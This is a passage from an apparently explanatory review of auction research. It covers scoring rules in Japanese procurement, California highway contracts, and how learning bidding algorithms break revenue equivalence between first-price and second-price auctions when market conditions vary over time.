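The second row combines a change of scoring rule with a change of format, because Nakabayashi and Hirose simulated the quasilinear rule in a second-score auction. The buyer's gain is almost the same as from changing the format alone, so the new rule seems to add nothing to quality per yen, though it reduces the winner's profit further.

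The last two rows suggest that the ministry could do nearly as well with a simple price auction if it chose the right quality standard, and it would save the cost of evaluating technical proposals. But a poorly chosen standard would be expensive, and the ministry would need to know a good deal about firms' costs to choose well.

All these figures assume that limits on quality did not affect the firms' offers. The ministry capped quality points at 150 to 200, depending on the project, with an average of about 163. Winning firms offered 158 points on average, so some firms may have wanted to offer more than the cap allowed. If so, the estimates of their costs would be wrong, and so would the simulations based on them.

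Lewis and Bajari found larger benefits from scoring in a study of more than 1,300 California highway contracts awarded between 2003 and 2008. Projects awarded on price and completion time cost more than those awarded on price alone but finished much sooner. Lewis and Bajari estimated that the time saved was worth far more to drivers than the extra cost. Hanazono and colleagues estimated that taxpayers' welfare improved by about 19% overall. Estimating contractors' costs requires assuming equilibrium bidding, but comparing prices and completion times does not.

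Structural estimation can also allow for uncertainty about how reviewers will judge quality. Hanazono and colleagues cite work by Takahashi that does this for design-build contracts, in which one firm designs and builds a project.

### Bidders that learn

In online advertising, software places the bids and can adjust them after every auction. In 2022, Banchio and Skrzypacz simulated simple algorithms that learn to bid by trial and error. They often settled on low bids in first-price auctions but not in second-price auctions. First-price bidding became more competitive when the algorithms were told the lowest bid that would have won.

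*Time-Varyingness in Auction Breaks Revenue Equivalence* (Fujimoto, Ariu and Abe, 2026) shows that revenue can differ between first-price and second-price auctions without this kind of coordination if market conditions keep changing. Data from advertising auctions show daily and weekly cycles in bids. Second-price bidders can ignore these cycles, but first-price bidders have to keep learning as the distribution of rivals' values changes.

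Suppose two bidders' values are spread evenly over a range that changes over time. In equilibrium, each first-price bid is halfway between the bidder's value and the bottom of the range. If values run from 0 to 1, a bidder with value 0.6 bids 0.30. If the range changes to 0.2 to 2.2, the same bidder should bid 0.40. At first it still bids 0.30, because it has not yet learned that the bottom of the range has risen. When the range changes back, it bids 0.40 for a while, although 0.30 would be best.

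These errors would cancel out if bidders corrected them equally fast. But in Fujimoto and colleagues' model, bidders adjust faster when an adjustment would raise their expected payoff more. With two bidders, the estimated bottom of the range changes at a rate of

(true bottom − estimated bottom) / (2 × width of the range).

Bidders learn more slowly when the range is wide, because a small change in a bid is less likely to change who wins. In the example, the range is twice as wide when its bottom is at 0.2, so bidders correct their low bids half as fast as their high ones. If each phase lasts long enough for them to catch up, they underpay twice as much in total after each rise as they overpay after each fall. The seller therefore earns less than in a second-price auction.

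The result reverses if the range narrows as its bottom rises. Bidders then correct low bids faster than high ones, and the first-price auction raises more revenue. Fujimoto and colleagues prove both results for evenly spread values and any number of bidders, and their simulations show the same pattern for other distributions.

All bidders in the model make the same error, so the bidder with the highest value still wins and both formats allocate the object the same way. Revenue equivalence fails because the payment formula requires bidders to choose their best bids, and first-price bidders no longer do so.

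The model assumes that second-price bidders already know to bid their values. If they had to learn this by trial and error, their bids could also be wrong for a time. Fujimoto and colleagues have not yet tested their prediction on real auction data, and suggest that future models should let bidders learn at different speeds.
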